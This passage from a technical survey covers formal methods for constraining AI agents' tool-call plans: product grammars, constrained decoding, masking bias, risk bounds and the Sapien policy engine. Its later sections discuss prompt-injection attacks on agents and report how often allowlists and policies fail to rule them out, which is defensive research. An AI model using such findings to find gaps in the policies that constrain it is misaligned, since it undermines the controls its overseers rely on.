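The construction pairs every symbol of the original grammar with every state of the automaton. In the toy language, `plan[100]` stands for the plans whose tree gets state 100 from the running constraint's automaton. Each grammar rule is then copied once for every combination of states that agrees with the automaton's transitions. The three bits of a state again record whether a subtree contains a `read`, a `send` with no `ask` above it, and such a `send` after a `read`. The new rules are:

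```
start      →  plan[000] | plan[100] | plan[010] | plan[110]
plan[q]    →  step[q]
plan[r]    →  plan[p] ";" step[q]      where seq(p,q) → r
step[100]  →  "read"
step[010]  →  "send"
step[000]  →  "skip" | "ask(" plan[000] ")" | "ask(" plan[010] ")"
step[100]  →  "ask(" plan[100] ")" | "ask(" plan[110] ")" | "ask(" plan[111] ")"
```

The rules for `start` leave out `plan[111]` because 111 is the rejecting state. A program then removes the symbols that derive no text, using the same search as the emptiness test. Here it removes `step[110]` and `step[111]`, because no single step ends in either state. The resulting grammar has 26 rules, plus four for `start`, compared with six in the original.

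The result generates a text exactly when the text's tree meets the constraint. This relies on every text having only one tree, because in an ambiguous grammar a text could have both a permitted tree and a forbidden one.

If the automaton is deterministic and has n states, a rule with k grammar symbols on its right-hand side produces at most nᵏ copies in the product grammar, because the states on the right determine the one on the left. The product grammar therefore has at most |G| · nᵏ rules, where |G| is the number of original rules and k is the largest number of such symbols in any rule. In the toy language, k is 2 and n is 5. A JSON object with ten fields would make k equal to 10, but the binary encoding of JSON trees reduces it to 2.

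The product grammar determines what may come next:

| Text so far | What may follow |
|---|---|
| `read` | `;` or the end |
| `read;` | `read`, `skip`, `ask(` |
| `ask(read;` | `read`, `send`, `skip`, `ask(` |
| `ask(read; send` | `;` or `)` |
| `ask(read; send)` | `;` or the end |
| `ask(read; send);` | `read`, `skip`, `ask(` |

After `read;` at the top level, the parser has a `plan[100]`. Adding `send` would make it a `plan[111]`, and any extension of a `plan[111]` is also a `plan[111]`. No rule for `start` accepts a `plan[111]`, so the decoder blocks `send`. After `ask(read;`, adding `send` also produces a `plan[111]`, but the decoder allows it because the last rule in the grammar accepts a `plan[111]` between `ask(` and `)`.

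If a policy has several constraints, the engineer needs the product with all of them at once, because separate masks can miss a contradiction between them. The contradictory overnight policy from earlier combined the running constraint with a ban on `ask` and a requirement that a `send` follow a `read`. Each condition alone leaves `read;` completable. Together, the first blocks `send`, the second blocks `ask(`, and the third blocks the end token, so the model could only add `read` and `skip` until it ran out of tokens. In the joint product, `start` derives nothing, so the engineer finds the contradiction before deployment.

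### From the grammar to a token mask

Grammar engines usually process text in two stages. A lexer groups characters into terminals, the smallest units the grammar uses, such as `read` or `ask(`. A parser then checks the sequence of terminals, using a stack to remember which rules it has begun but not finished. A language model's tokens don't always correspond to single characters or whole terminals. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of `tru`, which is only part of a JSON terminal, and `}]`, which contains two.

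Suppose a model's vocabulary includes the tokens `s`, `se` and `;send`. After `read;` at the top level, the decoder must block `se` but allow `s`, which could become `skip`. After `read`, it must allow `;` but block `;send`, although `;send` is harmless inside an `ask`. A mask based only on the next terminal would get some of these cases wrong.

Checking every token with the lexer and parser gives the right answer but is slow, since current vocabularies have well over 100,000 tokens. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, reduce the work with a precomputed table that lists, for each lexer state and token, the terminal sequences the token could begin. Many tokens share a sequence, so at run time the parser tests sequences instead of individual tokens, and the table maps the results back to tokens. They build the table with a transducer that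 turns tokens into characters, an idea from *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, which solved the alignment problem for regular languages and deterministic context-free languages.

Other engines save work by classifying tokens in advance, for each parser state, as always acceptable, never acceptable, or dependent on the stack. In the toy language, `)` is acceptable after a finished step only if an `ask(` is still open. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes these classifications only for the states that a model reaches, which matters for agents because their list of tools can change with every request. The engine also lets a model write free text until a tag such as `<function=get_weather>` appears, and then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments. When the call is complete, the engine returns to free text, so a rule that links two calls needs a single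 grammar covering both.

These optimisations have caused bugs. Park and colleagues found engines that blocked tokens they should have allowed, and others that never finished preprocessing simple grammars. Bhat and colleagues then used Lean, a program for checking proofs, to verify Park and colleagues' own method, and found that the published construction could allow the end token before a terminal was finished. For the terminal (ab)*a, it accepted `ab` as complete. They corrected the construction and proved that the new version allows a token exactly when some continuation leads to a text the grammar accepts.

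The theorem requires that every character be a token, that the lexer and parser have no dead ends, and that some whitespace character be able to separate any two terminals without changing the meaning. Python and YAML may fail the last condition because their indentation carries meaning. *Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) describes a different decoder that handles Python's indentation and is exact for the grammars of Tree-sitter, a widely used parsing framework, though without a machine-checked proof.

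### What a mask costs per token

Park and colleagues reported 5 to 32 milliseconds per token in 2025. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, brought this down to microseconds with a method called PSC. They proved that the parser stacks after which a given token is valid form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. PSC merges the automata for all tokens into one, which reads the current stack once and returns a mask prepared in advance. The table gives the average time per token, in microseconds, with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens:

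| Engine | Java | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Formatron | 393,540 | failed |
| XGrammar | 309,514 | 26,258 |
| GreatGramma (Park and colleagues) | 21,403 | 8,556 |
| LLGuidance | 1,352 | 73 |
| PSC | 2.4 | 2.3 |

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. On a subset of SQL, *GRID (2026)* measured a median of 72 microseconds for XGrammar with one vocabulary and 589 with another. The PSC experiments give averages of about 300,000 microseconds or more on their SQL grammar. Medians hide slow steps, but 99% of XGrammar's steps in the GRID tests took less than 32,000 microseconds. Much of the difference may be due to the larger grammar in the PSC experiments, which the PSC team had to convert by hand into XGrammar's format.

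A 13-billion-parameter model can take around 80 milliseconds to produce a token, so a mask that takes one or two milliseconds to compute hardly slows it down. The delay matters more for small models and for servers that process many requests at once. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* recomputes masks on the graphics processor in microseconds instead of storing any table. It also saves time by writing text without running the model when only one continuation is allowed. In the toy language, for example, only `k(` can follow `as`.

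PSC's speed depends on preprocessing. With Llama 3's vocabulary, this took 28 seconds and 3 GiB of memory for an average JSON schema, about eight minutes and 41 GiB for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 GiB for SQL. Preprocessing a product grammar with 25 times as many rules could therefore be impractical for a whole programming language, though probably not for a small plan language. There appear to be no published measurements of product grammars.

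PSC accepts only deterministic grammars, which a parser can process from left to right without guessing. The product construction keeps the grammar deterministic if the tree automaton is deterministic, because a parser that builds the tree from the bottom up can then compute each node's state without guessing as soon as it completes the node.

### Visibly pushdown automata

For formats with explicit brackets, an engineer can build a left-to-right automaton instead of a product grammar. *Visibly Recursive Automata* (Dubrulle, Bruyère and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard model, the visibly pushdown automaton, which divides its input symbols into calls, returns and internal symbols. The automaton pushes a symbol onto its stack at every call, pops it at the matching return, and leaves the stack unchanged on internal symbols. In JSON, `{` and `[` are calls and `}` and `]` are returns,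 once a lexer has separated out any brackets inside strings.

In the toy language, `ask(` is a call, `)` is a return, and everything else is internal. The automaton can enforce the running constraint on a well-formed plan with two bits. The first records whether a `read` has occurred, and the second records whether the current position is inside an `ask`. At `ask(`, the automaton pushes the second bit onto the stack and sets it to 1. At `)`, it restores the old value from the stack. It rejects at a `send` if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0.

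On `ask(read; send); send`, the automaton sets its second bit to 1 when it enters the `ask`, sets its first bit to 1 at the `read`, and allows the first `send`. The closing bracket restores the second bit to 0 but leaves the first at 1, so the automaton rejects at the second `send`. Unlike the bottom-up automaton, it can reject permanently at that point, because `ask(` comes before its contents in the text.

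The same approach works for every regular tree language written with brackets. At an opening bracket, the automaton pushes the states of the subtrees it has already finished onto its stack, and at the closing bracket it combines them with the state of the bracket's contents. A decoder must also detect dead ends early, so the automaton can carry down the set of states still acceptable given the surrounding text. For the running constraint, at the top level this set contains every state except 111, and inside an `ask` it contains all five states. The second bit records which set applies.

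Equivalence and inclusion are decidable for visibly pushdown automata, although equivalence is undecidable for pushdown automata in general. Visibly pushdown automata are also closed under union, intersection and complement. An engineer can therefore run the earlier policy checks directly on the automaton inside the decoder.

The disadvantage is the size of the automata. Dubrulle and colleagues report that their earlier JSON validator, which used visibly pushdown automata, was slower than the best conventional validators for this reason. They propose replacing one large automaton with a collection of small finite automata that call each other. The two models are equally expressive, and each can be converted into the other with only a polynomial increase in size.

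### ChopChop: pruning syntax trees during generation

ChopChop is the closest working system to a tree-constrained decoder. Nagy and colleagues presented it in January 2026 at POPL, a programming languages conference. For each prefix of the output, ChopChop builds a finite description of the possibly infinite set of syntax trees that completions could have. A hand-written function removes the trees that violate the constraint, and a final test checks whether any remain. If none do, the decoder discards the last token and samples a different one.

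In one ChopChop example, the model must write a sum of odd integers with an even total. If the model has written `1+2`, ChopChop blocks `+`, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another `2`, because the number could still become 221, and 1+221 is a correct answer.

In the first of Nagy and colleagues' two tasks, the model rewrites a program in a small functional language as an equivalent one. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so they define it by a list of rewrite rules, such as x + y → y + x. A data structure called an e-graph stores the programs reachable in a limited number of rule applications, and these programs form a regular tree language. ChopChop intersects the trees possible after the prefix with a tree automaton for that language, so it checks exactly whether the prefix can be completed to one of the stored programs.

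The second task is to write type-correct programs in a subset of TypeScript. The set of well-typed programs is not a regular tree language, even for very simple typed languages, so ChopChop's pruning function has to over-approximate it, keeping every well-typed program but also some ill-typed ones. The decoder can therefore follow a prefix that no well-typed program begins with. A separate check of the finished program prevents the decoder from returning an ill-typed one.

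Nagy and colleagues tested three open models at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is. There were ten rewriting tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks, giving 50 and 360 runs per model. The rewriting tasks came in two versions, one of which told the model to mark off its code with backticks. The table shows the number of successful runs:

| Task and method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
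|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, no constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting, grammar only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting, ChopChop | 33 | 43 | 42 |
| Rewriting with backticks, no constraint | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Rewriting with backticks, grammar only | 1 | 23 | 15 |
| Rewriting with backticks, ChopChop | 45 | 41 | 38 |
| TypeScript, no constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| TypeScript, grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
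| TypeScript, ChopChop | 274 | 339 | 319 |

A TypeScript program counted as a success if it compiled, whether or not it did what the task asked. A specialised type-checking decoder did better than ChopChop, with 337, 351 and 347 successes, mainly because it supports more of the language. Using the grammar alone did worse than using no constraint because the grammar blocked valid TypeScript outside the chosen subset.

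The grammar also failed to stop the models from writing prose instead of code. In the functional language, placing words next to each other applies a function, so the parser accepted a CodeLlama 7B sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program" as a series of function calls. ChopChop blocks such text because a program full of undefined names cannot be equivalent to the original. A grammar for an agent's plans could have the same weakness if it allows free text.

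ChopChop added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, task and temperature. CodeLlama 13B takes 81 milliseconds per token without constraints on the same hardware, so in many settings ChopChop more than doubled the time per token. It is a largely unoptimised Python program that analyses every prefix during generation. A constraint compiled into a product grammar could instead run on grammar engines, which are much faster.

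A weak MSO constraint always allows an exact check like the one in the rewriting task. The formula compiles to a tree automaton, so the trees it permits form a regular tree language. The parse trees of all texts that begin with a given prefix also form one, since a finite automaton can check that a text starts with that prefix. The intersection of the two languages is therefore regular, and the emptiness test decides whether it contains a tree. An engineer would need an over-approximation only if the automaton were too large to build.

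### How masking changes what the model writes

Masking guarantees a permitted output, but not the one the model would have been most likely to write among those permitted. Suppose that, given some prompt, a model writes only three plans:

| Plan | Without a mask | Among permitted plans | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read; send` | 0.80 | – | 0 |
| `ask(read; send)` | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| `read; skip` | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

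The third column divides each permitted plan's original probability by their total, 0.20. A masked decoder produces a very different distribution. The model begins with `read` with probability 0.85, which the mask allows. After `read;` the decoder blocks `send`, and all the probability goes to `skip`. The user usually gets a plan that opens the file and does nothing with it, although without the mask the model was three times as likely to write the useful permitted plan as this one.

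To reproduce the third column, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would meet the constraint if it continued freely after that token. A mask replaces that chance with 1 if it is above zero. *The Parser Already Knows (2026)* illustrates the error with binary strings of length five, where a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. This rule permits 17 strings. If the model chooses every digit at random, each permitted string should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 probability 1/2.

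A mask can also lead the model to a poor completion. In one of the ChopChop experiments, CodeLlama 7B declared a variable as constant and tried to change it some lines later. The type checker blocked the change, but the declaration was already part of the text. Nagy and colleagues report that in such conflicts models tend to fill the rest of the output with comments or whitespace, and in the worst cases write deeply nested arithmetic until the time limit expires.

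The simplest remedy is to let the model write whole plans without a mask and discard those that violate the constraint. This reproduces the third column exactly, but takes 1/0.20 = 5 attempts on average in the example, and far more if the model rarely complies. Sequential Monte Carlo is a compromise that extends many partial outputs in parallel and repeatedly drops or copies them according to weights that correct for the mask. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals (2026)* improves the choice of tokens by combining an automaton for the constraint with a simpler statistical model that approximates the language model. On three benchmarks, this method needed far fewer parallel outputs than versions based on ordinary masks. It also guarantees a permitted output within any given token limit, whereas under an ordinary mask a model can keep opening new `ask(` brackets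 and run out of tokens before closing them.

Another option is to train the model for the grammar. *GrammarRL (2026)* does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs to which an unchanged copy of the model assigns high probability given the input, and from which that copy could reconstruct the input. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved constrained decoding by 9.8 points on average without slowing generation. However, engineers would have to repeat the training when the grammar changes, which makes it less attractive for a policy they edit often.

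It may be enough to leave the model's reasoning unconstrained. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let models reason in free text and switch on the grammar only when a trigger token appears. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B answered 48.9% correctly when its reasoning also had to fit the JSON format, and 77.9% when only the final answer did. Gemma 2 9B, also from 2024, scored 84.2% and 86.9%, so the harm varies greatly between models. The method suits plans because text that calls no tools can be left unmasked without weakening a constraint on the plan.

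Masks can also improve results, particularly for small models that make many formatting errors. In the PSC experiments, enforcing a JSON schema raised the share of exactly correct answers from 55.6% to 68.7% for a Llama model with one billion parameters, and from 28.3% to 56.6% for a Gemma model with 270 million. A Qwen model with 500 million parameters gained only three percentage points. The models often missed the format these tasks required. A safety constraint is different because it may block content the model would otherwise produce, rather than correct its formatting.

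### Bounding how often the unmasked model complies

The distortion is small if the model would nearly always meet the constraint anyway. BEAVER, the program that Wadhwa and colleagues first published in December 2025, can check this for one prompt at a time by bounding the probability of a permitted response.

A revised version of BEAVER saves work by discarding a partial response as soon as it violates the condition, so the condition must be testable on prefixes. For a condition that applies only to finished outputs, Wadhwa and colleagues suggest accepting every prefix that could still lead to success and then checking the finished output. For a tree constraint, the product grammar can test whether a prefix could still lead to success. In the example with three plans, BEAVER would need the model's probabilities only at the start, after `read` and after `read;`. It could then discard every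 response that begins with `read; send`, which lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.20.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested the revised version on 12 open models and four kinds of failure: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code, stereotyping and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that at least 10% of the model's responses to it violate the condition. On six of the models, they compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and had ten times the computing budget. The table gives the average share of prompts that each method certified as risky:

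| Failure | BEAVER | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked email address | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| Insecure code | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Stereotyping | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Toxic language | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The email responses had at most 16 tokens, so sampling could cover most of the likely ones. On the other tasks, with up to 32 or 48 tokens, much of the sampling repeated probable responses it had already found. BEAVER took between 9 and 19 seconds per prompt on average.

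The bounds apply to a single prompt, but random sampling can extend them to a population of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 texts at random from a distribution of adversarial introductions and placed each before the same request for an email address. BEAVER certified 29 of the 50 prompts as risky for Llama 3.2 3B. With 95% confidence, between 43% and 72% of prompts built this way would be certified as risky for this model.

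BEAVER needs the model's full token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. A plan with several tool calls would also be much longer than 48 tokens. The bounds could then stay too wide to be useful, unless the model concentrates its probability on a few plans or violates the constraint early.

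## Constraints the logic cannot express: equal values, unbounded counts and variable names

Compiling, checking and decoding all start from a finite tree automaton, but no such automaton exists for some common safety rules. A deterministic automaton with n states can pass only n different results from a subtree to the node above it. Among any n + 1 different subtrees, at least two therefore end in the same state, so replacing one with the other never changes whether the automaton accepts the tree that contains it.

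Suppose a payment tool requires the agent to write the account number twice, as transfer(a, b), and the two must match. Each number is a chain of digit nodes. If the numbers can be any length, then, as with the wrapper that runs every plan twice, an automaton that accepts every matching pair also accepts some pair that doesn't match. Real account numbers have a limited length, so an automaton can check them, but by the same argument it needs at least one state per number, which means at least ten billion states for ten-digit numbers.

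### Four rules that fail for the same reason

The table applies the argument to four rules that a company might want. The two children of a `task` node are the payees the user named and the agent's plan. The term let(v, p) declares the variable v for use inside p. In the table, s and t are different names that lead to the same state, and i and j are numbers, with i < j, that lead to the same state.

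| Rule | Tree the automaton must accept | Tree it then also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The payee is one the user named | task(s, pay(s)) | task(t, pay(s)) |
| Every variable used was declared | let(s, use(s)) | let(s, use(t)) |
| There are at least as many approvals as deletions | i approvals and i deletions | i approvals and j deletions |
| Total spending stays within the task's budget | a budget of i and spending of i | a budget of i and spending of j |

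Every weak MSO formula has an equivalent automaton, so no formula can state any of these rules. The first rule is particularly important for agents that handle money because, according to *NOMOS*, seven of AgentDojo's nine banking attack goals depend on whether the user named the target.

The same limit applies to type checking. A function call f(x) is well typed only if x has the type that f expects, and most typed languages have infinitely many types, such as int, int → int and (int → int) → int. This is why ChopChop could only over-approximate the well-typed programs. Nagy and colleagues call the limit a folklore result, which holds even for the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions.

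### Bounded versions and their size

An engineer can make all of these rules expressible by limiting what the automaton has to store. For example, "at most three deletions" means that no four different nodes have the label `delete`. Its automaton has five states, for zero, one, two, three and more than three deletions, and a limit of k deletions takes k + 2 states.

Comparing two counts takes more states. If a plan may contain at most k deletions and needs at least as many approvals as deletions, the automaton has to track both numbers up to k. This takes (k + 1)² + 1 states, which is 17 when k is 3 and 10,202 when k is 100. A fixed budget of $500 takes 50,002 states if the automaton counts cents, one for each possible total and one for overspending. A table with an entry for every pair of child states would have about 2.5 billion entries. Rounding every payment up to a whole dollar reduces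 this to 502 states and about 252,000 entries, but the automaton then rejects a few plans that are just within the budget.

For payees, the engineer can give each contact in an address book its own label. The rule for one contact then takes three states: one for subtrees in which the user names the contact, one for subtrees that contain a payment to the contact but no mention of them by the user, and one for subtrees with neither. A combined automaton for ten contacts has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and one for 50 contacts has about 7 × 10²³. A checker can avoid building the combined automaton by running the 50 small automata side by side, but only if it checks finished plans.

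Typing constraints also become expressible when there are only finitely many types. *First-order tree-to-tree functions* (2020) proves that, given finite sets of types and typed variables, first-order logic can define the well-typed linear lambda terms, which use each variable exactly once. *Almost Every Simply Typed Lambda-Term Has a Long Beta-Reduction Sequence* (2018) similarly relies on a boundedness assumption to describe simply typed terms with a regular tree grammar. Weak MSO could therefore type-check a plan language with a fixed list of types and variable names.

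Often the simplest solution is to wait to compile the rule until the user has typed a request, when the names and the budget in it are constants. The application can insert them into the formula and compile an automaton for that task, which only has to recognise the two or three payees the user mentioned. The engineer can no longer verify one policy for all tasks in advance, although a program could still verify each task's policy before the agent starts. This doesn't help with values that the agent discovers while working. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", nobody knows the recipient until the agent has read the list of transactions.

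### Extensions of the logic and the automata

Researchers have developed several extensions of tree automata and their logics to cover such rules. Each extension makes some of the earlier questions about policies harder, and some become undecidable. The third column below shows results for the emptiness problem, and the fourth for inclusion.

| Addition | Example of a rule | Can any plan meet the rule? | Does one rule imply another? |
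|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a single value | every payment is below $500 | decidable | decidable |
| Equality of subtrees at chosen places below a node | a payment repeats the account number in the invoice next to it | undecidable | undecidable |
| Equality of siblings only | the two account numbers in a transfer match | decidable | decidable |
| Equality across the whole tree | all transaction IDs differ | decidable | undecidable |
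| Equal data values, with two variables | every payee is one the user named | decidable | decidable |
| Comparison of counts, in a restricted form | there are as many approvals as deletions | decidable | undecidable |
| Arbitrary code | any rule a program can check | undecidable | undecidable |

**Conditions on a single value.** Symbolic tree automata, which *The Complexity of Checking Non-Emptiness in Symbolic Tree Automata* (2023) studies, read labels from a domain that may be infinite. Their rules test a label with a one-place predicate instead of naming a specific label. The predicates must form what *On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (2020) calls an effective Boolean algebra, which means that "and", "or" and "not" are computable and a program can decide whether any value satisfies a given predicate. One example in the 2020 paper uses intervals of integers, which suit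 amounts of money.

A policy contains only finitely many predicates, and these divide the infinite domain into finitely many classes. For example, thresholds at $100 and $500 divide payments into those below $100, those of at least $100 but below $500, and those of $500 or more. An engineer can treat these three classes as ordinary labels, and everything about weak MSO still applies. The number of classes can double with each predicate, though k thresholds on one number produce only k + 1. Symbolic automata save the engineer from spelling out digits, but their one-place predicates cannot compare the values at two nodes.

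Tree automata can compare values if their rules can require the subtrees at two specified places below a node to be equal or different. Comon and colleagues show that a program can still check a finished tree in polynomial time, and that these automata are closed under "and", "or" and "not", but emptiness is undecidable for them.

Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm solves in general. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of these pairs, with repetitions allowed, produces the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. An automaton with equality tests can accept exactly the trees that record a solution step by step. At each step, the tests check that both texts extend the previous ones by the two words of the same pair, and a final test checks that the finished texts are equal. A program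 that could decide emptiness for these automata would therefore solve Post's problem.

Emptiness becomes decidable again if the tests compare only children of the same node, as the rule for transfer(a, b) does. Deciding it takes polynomial time for deterministic automata. The search has to keep more than one example tree per state, because a rule that requires two different children cannot apply until two different trees are available.

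But an engineer could not compile weak MSO formulas into these automata. Compiling an existential quantifier erases the quantified variable's bits, so two subtrees that differ only in those bits pass a disequality test before the erasure and fail it afterwards. The usual binary encoding of JSON is also a problem, because it links each node to its next sibling. Barguñó, Creus and colleagues (2013) point out in *Decidable Classes of Tree Automata Mixing Local and Global Constraints* that this puts later siblings inside the node's subtree, so two equal values can become unequal.

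Barguñó and colleagues extend tree automata with conditions that apply once the automaton has assigned states to the entire tree. Such a condition can require that all subtrees in one state be equal to all those in another, or that no two subtrees in a given state be equal, wherever they are. The second kind can require every transaction in a plan to have its own ID. They proved that emptiness is decidable for these automata, which settled an open question. Satisfiability is also decidable for formulas of the form ∃X₁…∃Xₖ φ in which only the sets X₁ to Xₖ take part in the comparisons. It is undecidable if the formula can compare any sets.

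This form can describe a violation of the payee rule:

```
∃X∃Y( X contains exactly one node, the payee of some payment
    ∧ Y contains exactly the payees that the user named
    ∧ no subtree at a node of X equals one at a node of Y )
```

A program can therefore decide whether a grammar and an ordinary weak MSO policy together permit a payment to someone the user did not name. The payee rule is the negation of the formula that describes such a payment. Negation turns the leading "there is" into "for all", so the rule does not have the form the theorem requires, and the theorem does not cover questions about which plans obey the rule.

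Even if the only global conditions are equalities, inclusion is undecidable for these automata and checking a single tree is NP-complete. Barguñó and colleagues left the exact complexity of emptiness open. The best lower bound they knew was EXPTIME-hardness, and their algorithm relies on a bound that is probably far too large for practical use.

**Data values and two variables.** Instead of spelling a string as a subtree, a formula can treat it as a data value attached to a node, with a relation x ~ y that is true when x and y have the same value. The payee rule is then short:

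```
∀x( payee(x) → ∃y( named(y) ∧ x ~ y ) )
```

*Alternating Automata on Data Trees and XPath Satisfiability* (2008) reports a result by Bojańczyk and others that satisfiability on data trees is decidable for first-order logic with only two variables, the equal-value relation ~, and the relations for children and next siblings. The logic includes negation, so a program can also decide whether one policy written in it implies another. If formulas can also use the order of nodes, satisfiability is still decidable for sequences and for trees of limited depth. An engineer could therefore require each step of a flat plan to use only variables that an earlier step declared.

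With a third variable, satisfiability is undecidable even on sequences. Piórkowski (2026), in *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions*, explains that formulas can then describe grids, where equal data values link each cell to one in the next row, however far apart the two are in the sequence. If each row represents one moment in a Turing machine's run, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts. Full MSO with data comparison is undecidable for the same reason.

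Piórkowski's restricted version, Scoped MSO, has exactly the power of register automata, which are finite automata with a fixed number of registers for storing data values. Satisfiability is decidable if formulas compare values only for equality, or by their order on a dense scale such as the rational numbers. A single register is enough to detect a violation of the payee rule, because the automaton can guess the offending payee and check that no name matches. But the class is not closed under complement, so an engineer cannot settle inclusion by negating one policy. *Nominal Automata with Name Binding* (2016) notes that inclusion is often decidable for the deterministic versions of such automata, which can express less. *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* proves that even their emptiness problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial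 memory. All these register automata read sequences, so they suit flat plans better than nested ones.

**Counting.** Plain MSO can count only up to fixed thresholds, such as "at least 10 leaves", though on trees it can also test whether a number is even. Herrmann, Peth and Rudolph (2023) recall in *Decidable (Ac)counting with Parikh and Muller* that adding unrestricted comparisons between the sizes of sets makes satisfiability undecidable, even on strings. Satisfiability remains decidable if the comparisons use only set variables introduced by "there is" quantifiers at the front of the formula. One proof uses Parikh automata, which have finitely many counters and test them with linear inequalities at the end of the run.

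This is enough to express |delete| ≤ |approve|, where the bars stand for the number of nodes with a label. It can also express budgets if there are only finitely many prices. For example, if the prices are $5 and $20 and the tree represents the budget as a number of `credit` nodes, the rule is 5·|pay5| + 20·|pay20| ≤ |credit|. These two formulas compare only label counts, so their negations also have the permitted form, and a program can decide whether one implies the other. For formulas with quantified sets, implication is undecidable in general.

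Both rules concern totals, which may not be what the company wants. A plan that deletes ten files and then asks for ten approvals meets the first rule. Requiring enough approvals at every point of the plan means comparing two counts for each step, and the sets being counted then depend on a "for all", which the restriction excludes. It is easier to change the plan language so that each deletion must be the only child of its own `ask`. That rule is safer, and weak MSO can express it without counting.

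Engineers cannot combine the extensions freely. Herrmann and colleagues proved that their more general logic is decidable even on infinite trees, but it cannot test whether two subtrees are equal. Barguñó and colleagues found that emptiness would be undecidable if their automata could also compare the numbers of nodes in two states.

YakYak supports external predicates, which let ordinary code handle difficult tests. For the payee rule, a function could check whether the user's request names each payee and relabel the payee's node as `payee_named` or `payee_unnamed`. An automaton could then require every payment to an unnamed payee to be inside an `ask`.

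Questions about all possible plans remain decidable if the program allows the function to return either answer at any node. This is an over-approximation, so any guarantee the program proves holds whatever the function returns. If the program finds a witness, however, that plan may be impossible in practice, for example because the same name has a different label in two places.

### Sapien: what agents' tasks require

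The best evidence on how much agents need such rules comes from Sapien, a policy engine that researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented in October 2026. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that what an agent may do next depends on what it has already done and read. A language model writes a separate policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who controls a web page or an email cannot influence the policy. The engine then checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs.

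A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls, with operators for sequence, choice, repetition and interleaving. It can store a call's arguments and result in a variable and test later arguments with Python functions. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", a policy in this notation could be:

```
list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The agent must read the invoices first, may pay only Acme, and may pay only an amount that the function `on_invoice` finds in the stored result `inv`. Weak MSO could express the first two conditions, but the third compares a value in one call with a value from another, and that value isn't available until the agent has read the invoice.

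Two further features handle requests that contain few details in advance. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves a hole for the rest. Once the agent has the list, the language model writes a policy for the tasks on it, and the engine inserts that policy into the hole. A policy can also include a narrow yes-or-no question for a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker might trick that model into answering yes, but the rest of the policy would still apply.

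The engine compiles the expression into a nondeterministic finite automaton and tracks pairs of a state and the values stored so far. Suppose the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and reply to a question from Bob, and it starts by searching the inbox twice. Either search could belong to either job, so the engine keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards a message, only one possibility has the Acme invoice in the right variable, and the engine drops the other.

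#### What Sapien gives up

Tiffany and colleagues started from regular expressions for data words, which restrict comparisons to equality so that analysis stays decidable. They dropped the restriction because Sapien evaluates its predicates only at run time, on actual values. As a result, no algorithm can determine in general whether a Sapien policy permits a given kind of attack, or whether a new version is looser than the old one.

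The consequences are visible in their own evaluation. They wanted to know whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve an attacker's goal, which for a tree automaton would be an emptiness test. Instead, they checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed, replayed known attacks where available, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash search for a sequence the policy allowed. They decided the remaining cases by hand.

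#### Results

The evaluation assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool every language model that read untrusted data during the task. Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with an allowlist, a plain list of permitted tools that a language model wrote for each task. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The table shows the share of attacks that each type of policy ruled out:

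| Benchmark | Attacks | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The gap is larger on Toolathlon because the researchers wrote attacks for it that misuse the tools each task needs. An allowlist has to permit those tools with any arguments.

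Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without a policy. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer than agents without a policy, depending on the model, and agents with an allowlist completed up to two fewer. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. Many failures came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer had not seen. One predicate checked for "London Luxury Hotel", but the database entry was "London Luxury".

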